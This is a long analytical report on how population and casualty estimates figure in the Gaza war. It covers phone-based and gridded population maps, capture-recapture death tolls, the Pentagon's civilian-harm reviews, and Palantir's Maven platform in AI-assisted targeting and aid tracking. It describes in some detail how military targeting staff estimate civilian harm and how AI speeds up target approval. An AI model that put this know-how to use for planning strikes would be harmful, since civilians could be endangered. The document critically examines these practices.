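Aid agencies had to follow the evacuation orders, many of which referred to the numbered blocks, but no agency is publicly known to have used the military's population figures. OCHA made its own estimates, including one in December 2023 that some 50,000 displaced people were sheltering in an area, covering a fifth of Khan Younis, that Israel had just told people to leave. In August 2024 it estimated that more than 8,000 people were in the areas covered by three new orders, according to Gulf Today's *Only 11 per cent of territory of Gaza Strip not under evacuation* (2024). OCHA also kept geographical data on the orders, which Human Rights Watch (2025) used to map the areas under displacement.

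Outside researchers used the military's grid of 623 blocks to document displacement, without the population estimates behind it. CIR's *Forced displacement through evacuation order in Gaza* (2025) analysed displacement orders by block and found that they had included 500 blocks, 478 of them more than once and some up to 11 times.

The University of Oxford's *New study uses digital data to monitor unprecedented population displacement in Gaza* describes the study that came closest to a civilian version of the phone map. Edith Darin, Ridhi Kashyap and Douglas Leasure combined daily audience figures from Facebook's advertising system with demographic estimates, satellite images, records of fighting and the evacuation orders. They estimated that up to 70% of Gaza's population was displaced at the peak. The method shares some of the military's problems, because Facebook users also need power and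 a signal. But an error about one house hardly affects the results, because the team was estimating movement across the territory.

By 2026, the military was giving aid groups maps directly. NPR's *Shelling at night, gunfire by day in Israel's expanding zone of control* reports that in mid-March the military created what it called an "orange zone" running from north to south and required agencies to notify it before entering. Agencies suspended their work in the northern part of the zone until the rules became clear. Residents still living in the al-Shujaiya district said aid there had stopped in March.

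The link between official population estimates and the amount of aid is less clear. Israeli defence officials had made such a calculation in 2008, during the blockade of Gaza, when they worked out that residents needed an average of 2,279 calories a day and converted this into 106 truckloads of goods a day. The defence ministry released the document in 2012 after the Israeli rights group Gisha went to court, and said it was a draft that had never guided policy. In the recent war, FDD's Long War Journal (2025) reported new military details about aid together with a figure of almost 2 million people now living south of Gaza City. Officials presented these numbers side by side, but that does not show that the phone-based map determined how many trucks entered.

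A low population estimate would also affect aid. If 100 tonnes of food enter an area that officially has 200,000 people, each person appears to get 500 grams. If 300,000 people are actually there, each gets about 330 grams, and the shortage does not appear in the official figures.

### The legal argument over statistical estimates

Just Security argues that the practice breaches the duty of precaution. Before the strike, the military did not gather information on civilians that it could feasibly have obtained. Afterwards, it ignored warnings and did not carry out the reviews that would have exposed the error.

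Some of the authorities for the argument are Israeli. A government commission examined the 2002 killing of the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh, in which the bomb also killed 14 bystanders. It stressed the need for positive intelligence on whether civilians are near a target, and concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if officials had put proper resources into finding this out. Israel's Supreme Court, in its judgment on targeted killings, required the most thoroughly verified information. In 1999 the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set up a committee to review NATO's bombing. The committee reported in 2000 that commanders must have an effective system for gathering intelligence.

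The argument then depends on whether it was feasible to look at a building before striking it. Gaza is about 25 miles long and at most 7.5 miles wide, and Israeli drones cover it day and night. Just Security says the military could look at any building within minutes, so it could not justify routinely skipping that check. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, was more cautious, telling +972 that using imprecise statistics could violate the principle of precaution.

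The military has not set out its legal position on the formula. It could argue that nothing better was feasible in the first weeks of the war and that a rough number is better than none. It could also argue that Hamas, which it accuses of hiding fighters among civilians, has its own duty to protect them from attack. And it could cite the evacuation orders, which were themselves a precaution.

The gap of several hours before many strikes weakens the argument that time was short. An officer with seven hours before a strike has time to request drone footage, though the drones may be busy elsewhere, depending partly on how many targets the army has chosen to attack. Staff planning to bomb a low-ranking fighter at home that night can usually wait for an image, unlike a soldier calling for help under fire.

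The military might also rely on a narrow reading of Article 57. The article's duty to verify concerns whether the target is military, and nothing in it separately requires a count of the people nearby. Israel does not consider itself bound by the article's full wording in any case. However, an officer cannot judge proportionality without a reasonable idea of how many people are there. After the American warnings, it also became hard to argue that commanders reasonably trusted the model.

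Just Security concedes that no treaty clearly requires reviews after a strike and describes them only as good practice. Its case is therefore strongest against routinely using the formula without looking at the building, particularly after November 2023. It is weaker for an individual strike, because a court would need to know what else the officers had checked.

During the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Conventional intelligence put it at 1,400, and the true figure was 245. Just Security uses this example to argue that statistical estimates deserve a place in targeting if an army keeps checking them. But the mathematicians were estimating a national total, much as the phone data estimate the population of a block. A pilot could not have used their method to find out how many tanks were in a particular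 shed.

### LandScan, WorldPop and the US casualty tables

Most agencies and armed forces lack the kind of access Israel has to Gaza's phone network. They can start from public population grids such as LandScan and WorldPop, two of the best known.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has produced LandScan since the late 1990s with funding from US defence agencies. LandScan spreads census counts over squares about a kilometre wide at the equator, using data on features such as roads, slope and land cover. Each square's figure is its ambient population, the average number of people present over 24 hours. A school with 600 pupils for six hours a day would add 150 to its square, although it holds either 600 pupils or none. This average is useful to a disaster planner who does not know when an earthquake will strike, but it misleads anyone choosing an hour for an attack.

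LandScan has documented uses in both disaster relief and military planning. The US Geological Survey has used it in its PAGER system, which estimates within about half an hour of an earthquake how many people felt strong shaking, so that governments and relief agencies know how much help to send. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency has used it in HPAC, software that predicts how a toxic cloud would spread from a weapon or a bombed chemical plant, to estimate how many people the cloud would reach. A plume can cross many grid squares, so the coarse grid causes less error there than it would for a single bomb.

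For ordinary bombs, US staff use a different calculation, set out in a 2012 Joint Staff instruction. They estimate casualties from the floor area of nearby buildings and standard day and night densities for each type of building. If the density for houses at night were four people per 1,000 square feet, a house of 6,000 square feet would count as holding 24. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists the software tool DCiDE for collateral damage estimates. Standard densities reflect normal occupancy, so unless an analyst corrects them, they are too high for a street that everyone has fled and too low for a house full of displaced relatives.

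WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, publishes free population grids with squares about 100 metres wide. Its main method uses a model trained on census data and on features such as buildings, roads and night-time lights to give each square a weight. The software then divides each district's census total among its squares according to these weights. UNOSAT uses the grids to estimate how many people live in flooded areas. WorldPop researchers also helped Burkina Faso estimate the population of places that its 2019 census takers could not enter because of armed violence.

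The north district of Velm had 20,000 people before the war, so a square with 1% of the total weight would get 200. About 12,000 people remain, but the grid still counts all 20,000. An agency could correct it by multiplying every square by 0.6, which gives 120 for this one. This assumes, as the Israeli officers did, that people leave every part of an area at the same rate. The corrected grid would be good enough to plan water deliveries, but no better than the phone formula at showing which building is full.

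Anyone can download WorldPop's grids, so an armed force could use them for strike estimates, though none is publicly known to have done so. Like damage maps, the grids would be most useful to an army with little surveillance of its own. Such an army could put the population figure for a 100-metre square into a strike file without recording its source.

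## Casualty estimates in relief planning and civilian-harm reviews

Israeli officers in Gaza estimated how many civilians a strike would endanger but seldom counted the dead afterwards. Aid agencies and researchers rely on the Gaza health ministry's death count, and several intelligence officials have told journalists that the Israeli military does too.

### What relief planners do with counts and estimates

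A count covers only recorded deaths, while an estimate also allows for unrecorded ones. On 26 November 2026 the ministry's count stood at 74,772 dead and 176,298 wounded, according to Anadolu's *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*. Some deaths enter the count late. Since the ceasefire of October 2025 the ministry had recorded 1,705 new killings, and rescuers had also recovered 851 bodies, many of them probably of people who had died earlier.

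To distribute trauma supplies, agencies mainly need recent counts of the wounded at each hospital. Longer-term planning depends more on estimates. In September 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that about a quarter of Gaza's wounded would have acute and continuing rehabilitation needs. According to *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026), the WHO's figures included 3,000–4,000 amputations and more than 2,000 major head and spinal cord injuries. Agencies can use such numbers to decide how many artificial limbs to order and how many physiotherapists to train. If the same share held for the 171,800 people wounded by mid-March 2026, about 43,000 would need such rehabilitation.

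Appeals for money tend to use a single death toll because donors understand it quickly. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing how uncertain the toll is. Its model divides reported deaths by the reporting rate, the share of deaths counted, and treats that rate as uncertain. OCHA's figures for Gaza add up to 45,541 deaths from October 2023 to the end of 2024. If the health ministry had recorded 70% of deaths, the true number would be about 65,000, and if it had recorded half, about 91,000.

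Only a count with names can help a widow prove that her husband is dead or help an agency trace an orphan's relatives.

### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

Suppose hospital clerks in Velm list 100 people killed in the fighting, and volunteers who bury the dead list 80. Forty names are on both lists, so the lists together cover 140 people. Half of the volunteers' names also appear on the hospital list. If the volunteers' list is typical of all the dead, the hospital recorded half of them, and its 100 names imply a total of 200:

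100 × 80 ÷ 40 = 200.

About 60 people would then be on neither list. Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture, after biologists who mark and release animals, then count how many in their next catch are marked.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so a death on one is neither more nor less likely to be on the other. It also assumes that every death had a similar chance of being on a given list. Both assumptions often fail in a war. If the clerks and the volunteers both avoid a besieged quarter where another 50 people have died, the formula still gives 200 when the true total is 250. If the volunteers mostly bury people who never reached a hospital, the lists might share only 20 names, and the formula would give 400, which is too high.

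The clerks and volunteers may also spell the same name differently. If a matching program misses 10 of the 40 shared names as a result, the estimate rises to about 267, although the number of deaths has not changed.

### Two estimates for Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025), a capture–recapture study published in the Lancet, compared the health ministry's hospital lists, a ministry online survey and obituaries on social media. The obituary list extended work by Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm, which had compared names from public sources with the official lists.

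With three lists, researchers can relax the independence assumption. If people in the ministry's survey also appear in obituaries unusually often, a model can account for that link. Jamaluddine and colleagues fitted several models with different links between the lists and averaged the results. They estimated 64,260 deaths from traumatic injury between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525.

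The ministry had counted 37,877 deaths, 41% fewer than the estimate. The estimate is therefore 70% higher than the count, but the Lancet's press release, which appears in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, mistakenly gives it as 41% higher.

Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, told the NZ Herald that the study convinced him the count was too low, but that the result was "a lot more uncertain" than the paper suggested. Two of the three lists the study used came from the ministry, so it was not fully independent of the official figures.

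Spagat's own team used a household survey instead (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026, *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*). Interviewers visited 2,000 households around New Year 2025 and asked who had lived there on 6 October 2023 and what had happened to each person. Of 9,729 people, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match Gaza's pre-war population, the team estimated 75,200 violent deaths up to 5 January 2025, with an interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count for the same period was 49,090, about 35% lower.

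The survey had different weaknesses from the list study. The interviewers could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, so they interviewed people displaced from those areas. Households with no survivors could not be interviewed. One team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 deaths, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100, still well above the ministry's count. The researchers also treated an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. Both studies found that the ministry missed between a third and two-fifths of violent deaths, and because their methods differ so much, this agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

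Food and health planners also need to know the causes of death. The survey implies 7.2 non-violent deaths per 1,000 people a year, or about 0.2 per 10,000 a day. The IPC, the international system for classifying hunger, normally requires at least two deaths per 10,000 a day from starvation or the combination of malnutrition and disease, among other evidence, before it declares a famine. Up to January 2025, violence killed far more people in Gaza than hunger and disease did. But the estimate soon went out of date, because the IPC found famine in Gaza City in August 2025.

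### Israeli intelligence and the health ministry's figures

US President Joe Biden said in October 2023 that he had "no confidence" in the Palestinian figures, and Israeli officials often dismissed them because Hamas controls Gaza's government. But in January 2024 the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Israeli intelligence had secretly watched ministry officials to test their data, judged the numbers reliable and begun using them in briefings. According to The New Arab, one source said the army checked how many bystanders it had killed only after strikes on senior Hamas members. For other strikes, the source trusted the ministry more than the army.

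An Israeli official gave a similar account in VICE News' *Israeli Intelligence Has Deemed Hamas-Run Health Ministry's Death Toll Figures Generally Accurate*, and two intelligence officials from NATO countries said their services also used the ministry's figures. In January 2026 Haaretz reported that the Israeli army accepted a toll of about 71,000 and was working out how many of the dead were combatants. An army spokesman replied that such reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026).

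The army's use of the figures is alleged, since all the sources are anonymous and no briefing paper is public, though the accounts support one another. They describe the army using the figures to judge the war's overall effect. Nobody has produced evidence that it used the ministry's figures to choose targets, and a total without addresses would be of little help for that. The ministry's published lists of names would be more useful, since an intelligence officer could check whether a man the army had tried to kill was among the dead. There is no public evidence that the army has used the lists for this kind of battle damage assessment.

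In June 2024 the US House of Representatives passed an amendment to stop the State Department from citing the ministry's count. Later that year Congress barred the Pentagon from publicly citing it as "authoritative", according to The Intercept's *Israeli Military Found Gaza Health Ministry Death Toll Was Accurate* (2026). Officials could still use the numbers in private.

### How 8,900 named fighters gave an 83% civilian share

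Gaza's health ministry does not separate civilians from fighters in its death toll. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, used a classified Israeli database to estimate the civilian share. The database listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, it recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, a total of 8,900.

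The ministry's total at that time was 52,928, according to Common Dreams. Subtracting the 8,900 leaves 44,028, or 83% of the total. The result depends heavily on both inputs, as the table shows. The table's total of 81,000 applies if the ministry was still missing 35% of violent deaths in May, and its figure of 20,000 is the number of militants that Israel's military chief said in January 2025 that his forces had killed.

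| Total deaths | Fighters among them | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 52,928 | 8,900 | 83% |
| 52,928 | 7,330 (certain deaths only) | 86% |
| 52,928 | 20,000 | 62% |
| 81,000 | 8,900 | 89% |
| 81,000 | 20,000 | 75% |

Intelligence sources told +972 that the database's count was probably too low, because it left out fighters the army could not name and people who fought without belonging to either group. They also said the higher public claims probably came from an older tally based on commanders' reports. In one case, a battalion in Rafah killed about 100 Palestinians and recorded all of them as terrorists, though an officer testified that all but two were unarmed.

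The subtraction also assumes that the ministry counted the dead fighters. The Israeli official who spoke to VICE News said the ministry did not report Hamas deaths. If that were entirely true, the 8,900 would have to be added to the 52,928, and the civilian share would be about 86%.

The army confirmed that the database exists. In its first response, in late July, it did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" that response and called the figures incorrect, but gave no alternatives. The 83% figure is therefore a reasonable calculation from a leaked official number, but not an official finding. It also cannot show whether a particular strike was lawful, because the rule of proportionality applies to each attack separately.

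### Outside allegations and the Pentagon's reviews

Armed forces can also use outside counts to review individual strikes. During the war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria, Airwars collected local reports of civilian deaths and sent them to the US-led coalition. Coalition staff compared the place and date of each allegation with their strike records. If they found no matching strike, they generally classed the allegation as not credible. Otherwise they reviewed video and other intelligence to decide whether the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. The coalition's monthly reports named Airwars as the source of many allegations. No public evidence shows that the coalition used Airwars' data to choose targets.

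By 2021 the US-led coalition against Islamic State had acknowledged at least 1,417 civilian deaths, while Airwars' minimum estimate was above 8,000. Part of the gap came from how the coalition reviewed possible civilian deaths. Its video might not show people killed indoors, and the New York Times, which obtained 1,311 of the reviews, reported in 2021 that investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

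The Pentagon tried to improve such reviews with a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. The plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026). The Pentagon then set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law, and assigned staff to every regional and functional command to advise on civilian harm, according to Hunke, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC). By October 2024 it had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts, CIVIC and the Stimson Center (2024) reported.

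Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut most of it. Staff learned in March 2025 that the policy office and the center would close (Ismay and Khan, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*). Hegseth had asked senior commanders to choose between a 65% staff cut, a small office in Washington and abolition. According to The Advocate, nine chose the staff cut, which preserved the most, and none supported abolition. Allam (2026) found in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that about 90% of the programme had gone by March 2026.

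The center stayed open with nine of its 40 staff. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report showing that the center also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Officials told Turse that superiors prevented the remaining staff from investigating major incidents such as the school strike in Minab. An AI assistant might sort allegations faster, but it cannot replace missing records or interview witnesses.

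In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general described civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive", according to ProPublica. The department was violating federal law and its own policy, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*. That August the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025, not counting strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). Because there are so few reviewers, a low count is weak evidence that few civilians were harmed.

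Criticism of these deaths may lead to a partial restoration of the programme, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (Rose and Allam, 2026). But in September the United States sent no delegation to a NATO-hosted meeting of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

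### Correcting forecasts with counts

Just Security proposes that armed forces compare each forecast with the deaths they find after the strike and use the difference to improve later forecasts. Reviewers could sort the results by weapon and type of building. A non-binding 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which 88 states have endorsed, encourages armed forces to collect such data.

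Suppose an air force in Velm carries out 100 strikes and forecasts three civilian deaths in each, or 300 in total. Counts afterwards show 900 deaths, so the staff multiply later forecasts by three. A strike originally forecast to kill eight civilians is now forecast to kill 24. If the limit were 20, like Israel's early in the Gaza war, that strike would need approval from a more senior officer.

Like the phone formula in Gaza, the corrected forecast can be right on average and wrong for every building. If 80 of the strikes killed nobody and 20 killed 45 people each, the new forecast of nine is too high for the 80 strikes and far too low for the 20. The staff would learn more by asking what the 20 buildings had in common. If most were shelters or had deep cellars, the staff could raise the forecast for such buildings or require drone footage before attacking them.

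Incomplete counts would also make the correction too small. If the counters found only 65% of the dead, as in Gaza, they would report 585 deaths and the staff would multiply forecasts by about two. For the strike with a forecast of eight, the corrected forecast would be 16, which is within the limit. Counts by the attacking units could miss even more deaths. In the Rafah case, the battalion's records would have shown no civilian deaths, and a model trained on them would have lowered its forecasts.

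Correcting casualty estimates can therefore make strikes easier or harder to approve. For example, a volunteer's truthful report that a strike killed nobody might help a commander approve the next one.

A military cannot use a national death toll to correct its casualty forecast for one building, so it would want the place and time of each death, and names to separate fighters from civilians. The same details show whether a strike killed its target. A hospital clerk who records them would normally keep legal protection as a civilian, but an armed group might still treat the clerk as an informer. Families might stop reporting deaths if an army could use the list to find a dead fighter's relatives.

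People who count casualties already face serious danger. ISIS murdered members of Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, a group of Syrian activists who reported on life and air strikes in the city. In Gaza, Israeli attacks on hospitals severely disrupted a casualty recording system that had worked well, according to an article on ReliefWeb. Formally linking casualty counts to targeting would give each side another reason to pressure the people who produce them, either to exaggerate deaths to raise forecasts or to hide deaths to lower them.

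An army can get much of the benefit by tracking casualties itself. It already has the strike time, the weapon and often the video, and it can fly a drone over the site afterwards. Its reviewers would still need outside reports of people who died under rubble or later in hospital, but they could work separately from the targeting staff and give them only a correction to the casualty estimates for each type of building. Outside casualty counters could decide case by case whether to send the reviewers a location, and local volunteers could remain anonymous. This arrangement works only if commanders cannot overrule reviewers or dismiss them for unwelcome findings, a condition the Pentagon's center did not meet in 2025.

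## The Maven platform in targeting, hurricane relief and Gaza aid tracking

The US armed forces combine satellite images, drone video and many other kinds of data on the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. They have used it to find targets in the Middle East and to direct supplies after a hurricane. Journalists have also reported its presence at the US-led centre in Israel that coordinates aid for Gaza, where data on food deliveries could end up on the same system as targeting data.

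### How Maven supports targeting

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label objects in drone images, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Google worked on it but let its contract lapse after its staff protested. Palantir developed most of the present system, which also uses technology from Amazon, Microsoft and several defence firms, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

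A target passes through the system roughly as follows:

1. Maven collects data from satellites, radars, drones, other sensors and intelligence reports, as Weeks (2026) describes in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*.
2. Computer vision, a kind of AI that recognises objects in images, marks possible military equipment, such as a rocket launcher, and its location.
3. The platform displays these marks on a map beside other information, such as the positions of friendly troops.
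4. An analyst checks a mark against other intelligence and proposes a target.
5. Staff choose a weapon, and a commander decides whether to strike.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in 2024 that such algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February that year. She said people checked the AI's work at every step. Bloomberg also reported that one targeting officer could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, or an average of 45 seconds each instead of two minutes. Soldiers recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or less than 30% in snow. The models have probably improved since, but 45 seconds gives an officer little time to catch their mistakes.

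Maven is now central to how the US military works. A five-year contract in 2024 extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told senior leaders that it would become a "program of record", a status that brings stable long-term funding. The change was due by the end of September (Aaj News, 2026, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says*). That month a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The department's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its access from 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand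 Maven Smart System account access*).

Patel and Bennett cite a Reuters report from March 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran, that Maven had supported thousands of strikes in the preceding weeks. The figure does not show how many of the targets were found by AI, because staff also use the platform for planning and logistics.

### Palantir

Billionaire investor Peter Thiel founded Palantir in 2003 with some funding from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm, according to Drop Site News' *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid* (2026). Palantir's customers include the US armed forces and immigration authorities, and the World Food Programme. The company sells Gotham, which helps soldiers identify targets and match them with weapons, and Foundry, which helps organisations manage supply chains.

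In January 2024, three months into the war in Gaza, Palantir announced a "strategic partnership" with the Israeli military for war-related missions. The company did not disclose which products it would provide.

Supply and targeting software can use much the same data. Suppose an army in Velm has a table of every place where a truck has stopped. A supply officer can search it for districts that no truck has reached in three days, and a targeting officer can search it for buildings that several trucks visit only at night. The second search might return an aid agency's depot, which receives its deliveries after dark because the roads are safer then.

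### Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene hit Florida in late September 2024 and caused floods and landslides as far north as the Appalachian Mountains. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to map road closures, mobile phone outages, supply needs and troop locations. Military Times reports that the maps were for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and US Northern Command, which oversees military operations in North America. The military had not used Maven for a hurricane before.

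In DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*, officials said Maven mainly let responders find areas not yet served and redirect food, water and medicine as new survey data arrived from FEMA.

Suppose a mountain valley has 900 people who each need four litres of drinking water a day, or 3,600 litres in all. A delivery spreadsheet lists the valley as served because 2,000 litres arrived that morning, a second spreadsheet gives the population, and a third shows that the only bridge closed at noon. A planner with all three on one map can see that the valley is 1,600 litres short and that the next delivery will have to go by helicopter.

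The officials said Maven saved staff from entering such information into spreadsheets by hand, but declined to give specific measures of success. It is therefore unclear how much time the system saved or whether more people received supplies because of it. The relief work was still going on when the officials spoke, so they may not have had results yet.

In the Hurricane Helene response, a documented case of a military platform being used for relief, the military tried to use public data as far as possible and to avoid anything specific to the battlefield. Officials would not explain how the relief work might help tune Maven for combat, though one said that working in unfamiliar conditions "will naturally enable us to be more effective no matter where we go". There is no evidence that relief data was then used for targeting. The military had no enemy to target in North Carolina, so families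 could report that they needed water without worrying that an air force would read the message.

### The coordination centre in Israel

The Civil-Military Coordination Center opened on 17 October 2025 in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, a week after the Gaza ceasefire took effect. CENTCOM (2025) said that about 200 American service members had set it up to help aid reach Gaza and monitor the truce, and that no US troops would enter the territory. The command invited governments, aid organisations and private companies to send representatives.

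On 7 November the centre replaced COGAT, the Israeli military unit that regulates aid to Gaza, in overseeing deliveries, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). A US official said the Israelis were now "part of the conversation". Americans worked on one floor of the building, Israeli military and intelligence staff on another, and foreign governments and aid organisations on a third.

In December, Major General Brad Hinson, who led the centre's humanitarian group, called the centre a "central platform" for solving delivery problems in real time, according to CENTCOM's *CMCC Achieves Gaza Support Milestone, Welcomes More Partners* (2025). By then the centre had helped to move more than 30,000 truckloads of aid and commercial goods into Gaza, and its engineers had mapped the estimated 60 million tons of debris to decide where clearance should start. An official photograph, CENTCOM's *Humanitarian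 aid route assessment at the Civil-Military Coordination Center* (2025), shows Colonel Anthony Marante analysing primary and alternate convoy routes.

The US military also used drones to monitor aid distribution. CENTCOM published a video from an MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can carry missiles, of what it described as Hamas members looting an aid truck in Khan Younis. An unnamed US official told Stars and Stripes that publishing the video was part of an effort to pressure Hamas. If so, the military was already using its aid monitoring for something other than delivering aid, though not for a strike.

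### What is known about Palantir's role there

CENTCOM has not mentioned Palantir or Maven in its statements about the centre. But a US Army photograph taken on 12 November 2025 shows American and German personnel in front of a monitor running Palantir software. The photograph appears in the +972 Magazine report *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy*, republished by Responsible Statecraft. Journalists on a tour eight days later photographed a screen showing Gaia, a Palantir mapping application that the company advertises as a way to "bring the battlefield into view".

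+972 also saw a seating chart that listed a "Maven Field Service Representative". The chart is good evidence that Maven support staff were meant to have a seat at the centre, but it does not show what they did. American officers could have used Maven there only to monitor the ceasefire.

The claim that Palantir tracks aid comes from three unnamed people in the diplomatic community who spoke to Drop Site News. They said the company had a permanent desk in the operations room, where staff followed convoys by drone, and that its representative fed data on convoys and distribution into Palantir's systems. Palantir did not answer questions from Drop Site or +972.

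*Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (Intelligence Online, August 2026) reported that Palantir also supplied the platform for a joint US-Israeli military intelligence centre in Kiryat Gat. Contractors, not serving soldiers, operated the software. The report concerns intelligence work and does not establish that aid data were on the same platform.

For aid data to contribute to a strike, they would have to pass through several stages. The evidence differs greatly between them.

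| Stage | Best public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The centre collects data on aid routes and deliveries | Statements and a photograph from CENTCOM | Documented |
| Palantir software runs at the centre | US Army photograph in Responsible Statecraft | Documented |
| Palantir's representative enters convoy data into its systems | Three unnamed sources in Drop Site News | Alleged |
| The convoy data reach targeting software | Palantir's documentation, which shows that its products can exchange data | Possible |
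| A targeting staff uses the data for a strike | None | Possible |

No public evidence links aid data from the centre to a particular strike. Drop Site wrote that data on delivery sites and truck routes could "in theory" pass from Foundry to Gotham. It noted that a feature called Type Mapping lets data entered in one product appear in the other, but that nobody outside the centre knew whether it used those products. Even if it did, an administrator would have to connect the two and give somebody permission to search the aid data.

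Israel, not the United States, has continued to bomb Gaza since the ceasefire, so the data would probably have to reach the Israeli military to be used in a strike. Yossi Kuperwasser, a former Israeli general, told Stars and Stripes that the usual rules for sharing American information still applied: "Whatever is valuable for Israel is shared." +972 argued that data held by Palantir were unlikely to stay in American hands, citing the two countries' long record of sharing intelligence. These are reasons to expect sharing in general, but they do not show that anyone shared convoy data.

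### How a delivery record could mislead a targeting staff

Suppose the depot in Velm receives 30 tonnes of food a week. At 500 grams per person per day, that is enough for about 8,600 people. The population map shows only 6,000 people in the area the depot serves, and they need 21 tonnes a week. An analyst who compares the two amounts finds nine tonnes unaccounted for and may suspect that an armed group is taking them.

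The population map may instead have missed 2,600 displaced people sheltering with relatives. A relief planner who found the same gap would send someone to count again. Because of the map's error, a targeting staff might find an ordinary delivery record suspicious, add the depot to a list of places to watch, and then read every visit by a man with a rifle as confirmation.

### Changes at the centre during 2026

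In February 2026 Major General Jasper Jeffers announced that the centre would become the operational headquarters of the Board of Peace, the body led by President Donald Trump that oversees policy on Gaza. Jeffers also commands the International Stabilization Force, a multinational force that the UN Security Council authorised for Gaza.

By May, seven diplomats had told Reuters that Washington planned to shut the centre and give its work to that force. They said the centre had no power to enforce the ceasefire or guarantee aid, according to Ynetnews. The number of US troops would fall from about 190 to 40. The force had already built a walled-off annex inside the centre, and three sources said American troops regularly refused entry to representatives of allied countries. The Board of Peace denied that the centre was closing, according to Dawn's *US to 'close its flagship Gaza mission'*.

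In June diplomats described the plan as a reorganisation under a new name, the International Gaza Support Center. The Yeshiva World's *GAZA PLAN OVERHAUL* quotes a European diplomat who had worked there calling it "terribly ineffective". The criticism weakens the idea that one platform had solved the delivery problem, though software could not open a crossing that Israel kept shut.

Israel then began to remove foreign representatives. It expelled the Dutch in August, according to a headline on NEWSru.co.il. Britain said its removal would harm peace efforts, Ynet reported on 28 August. The Yeshiva World's *Israel May Expel UK Officials From Gaza Coordination Center* reported that Israel had been considering the step because Britain criticised its policies towards the Palestinians. Each removal leaves fewer outsiders who could notice if aid data went to the wrong people.

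On 3 December 2026 Jeffers said that up to 500 members of the stabilisation force would deploy to Rafah within 60 days. Cornwell (2026), in *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*, notes that the force's UN mandate includes protecting aid deliveries, training police and ensuring Gaza is demilitarised. Israel's foreign ministry said the force's only mission would be to disarm Hamas. A force with both tasks would have reason to use delivery data both to protect convoys and to look for Hamas.

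### The case for one platform

One argument for a shared platform is speed. After Helene, responders no longer had to compare spreadsheets, and in a war the time saved might get water to a hospital a day earlier. Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, also said that bringing together more than 40 countries and organisations made it easier to "sort through fact from fiction" about where help was needed.

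A shared platform could also prevent strikes on aid workers. Humanitarian notification by email depends on several people passing the message on. If World Central Kitchen's coordinated plan had been on the drone crew's map in 2024, the crew might have recognised the cars or at least called to check.

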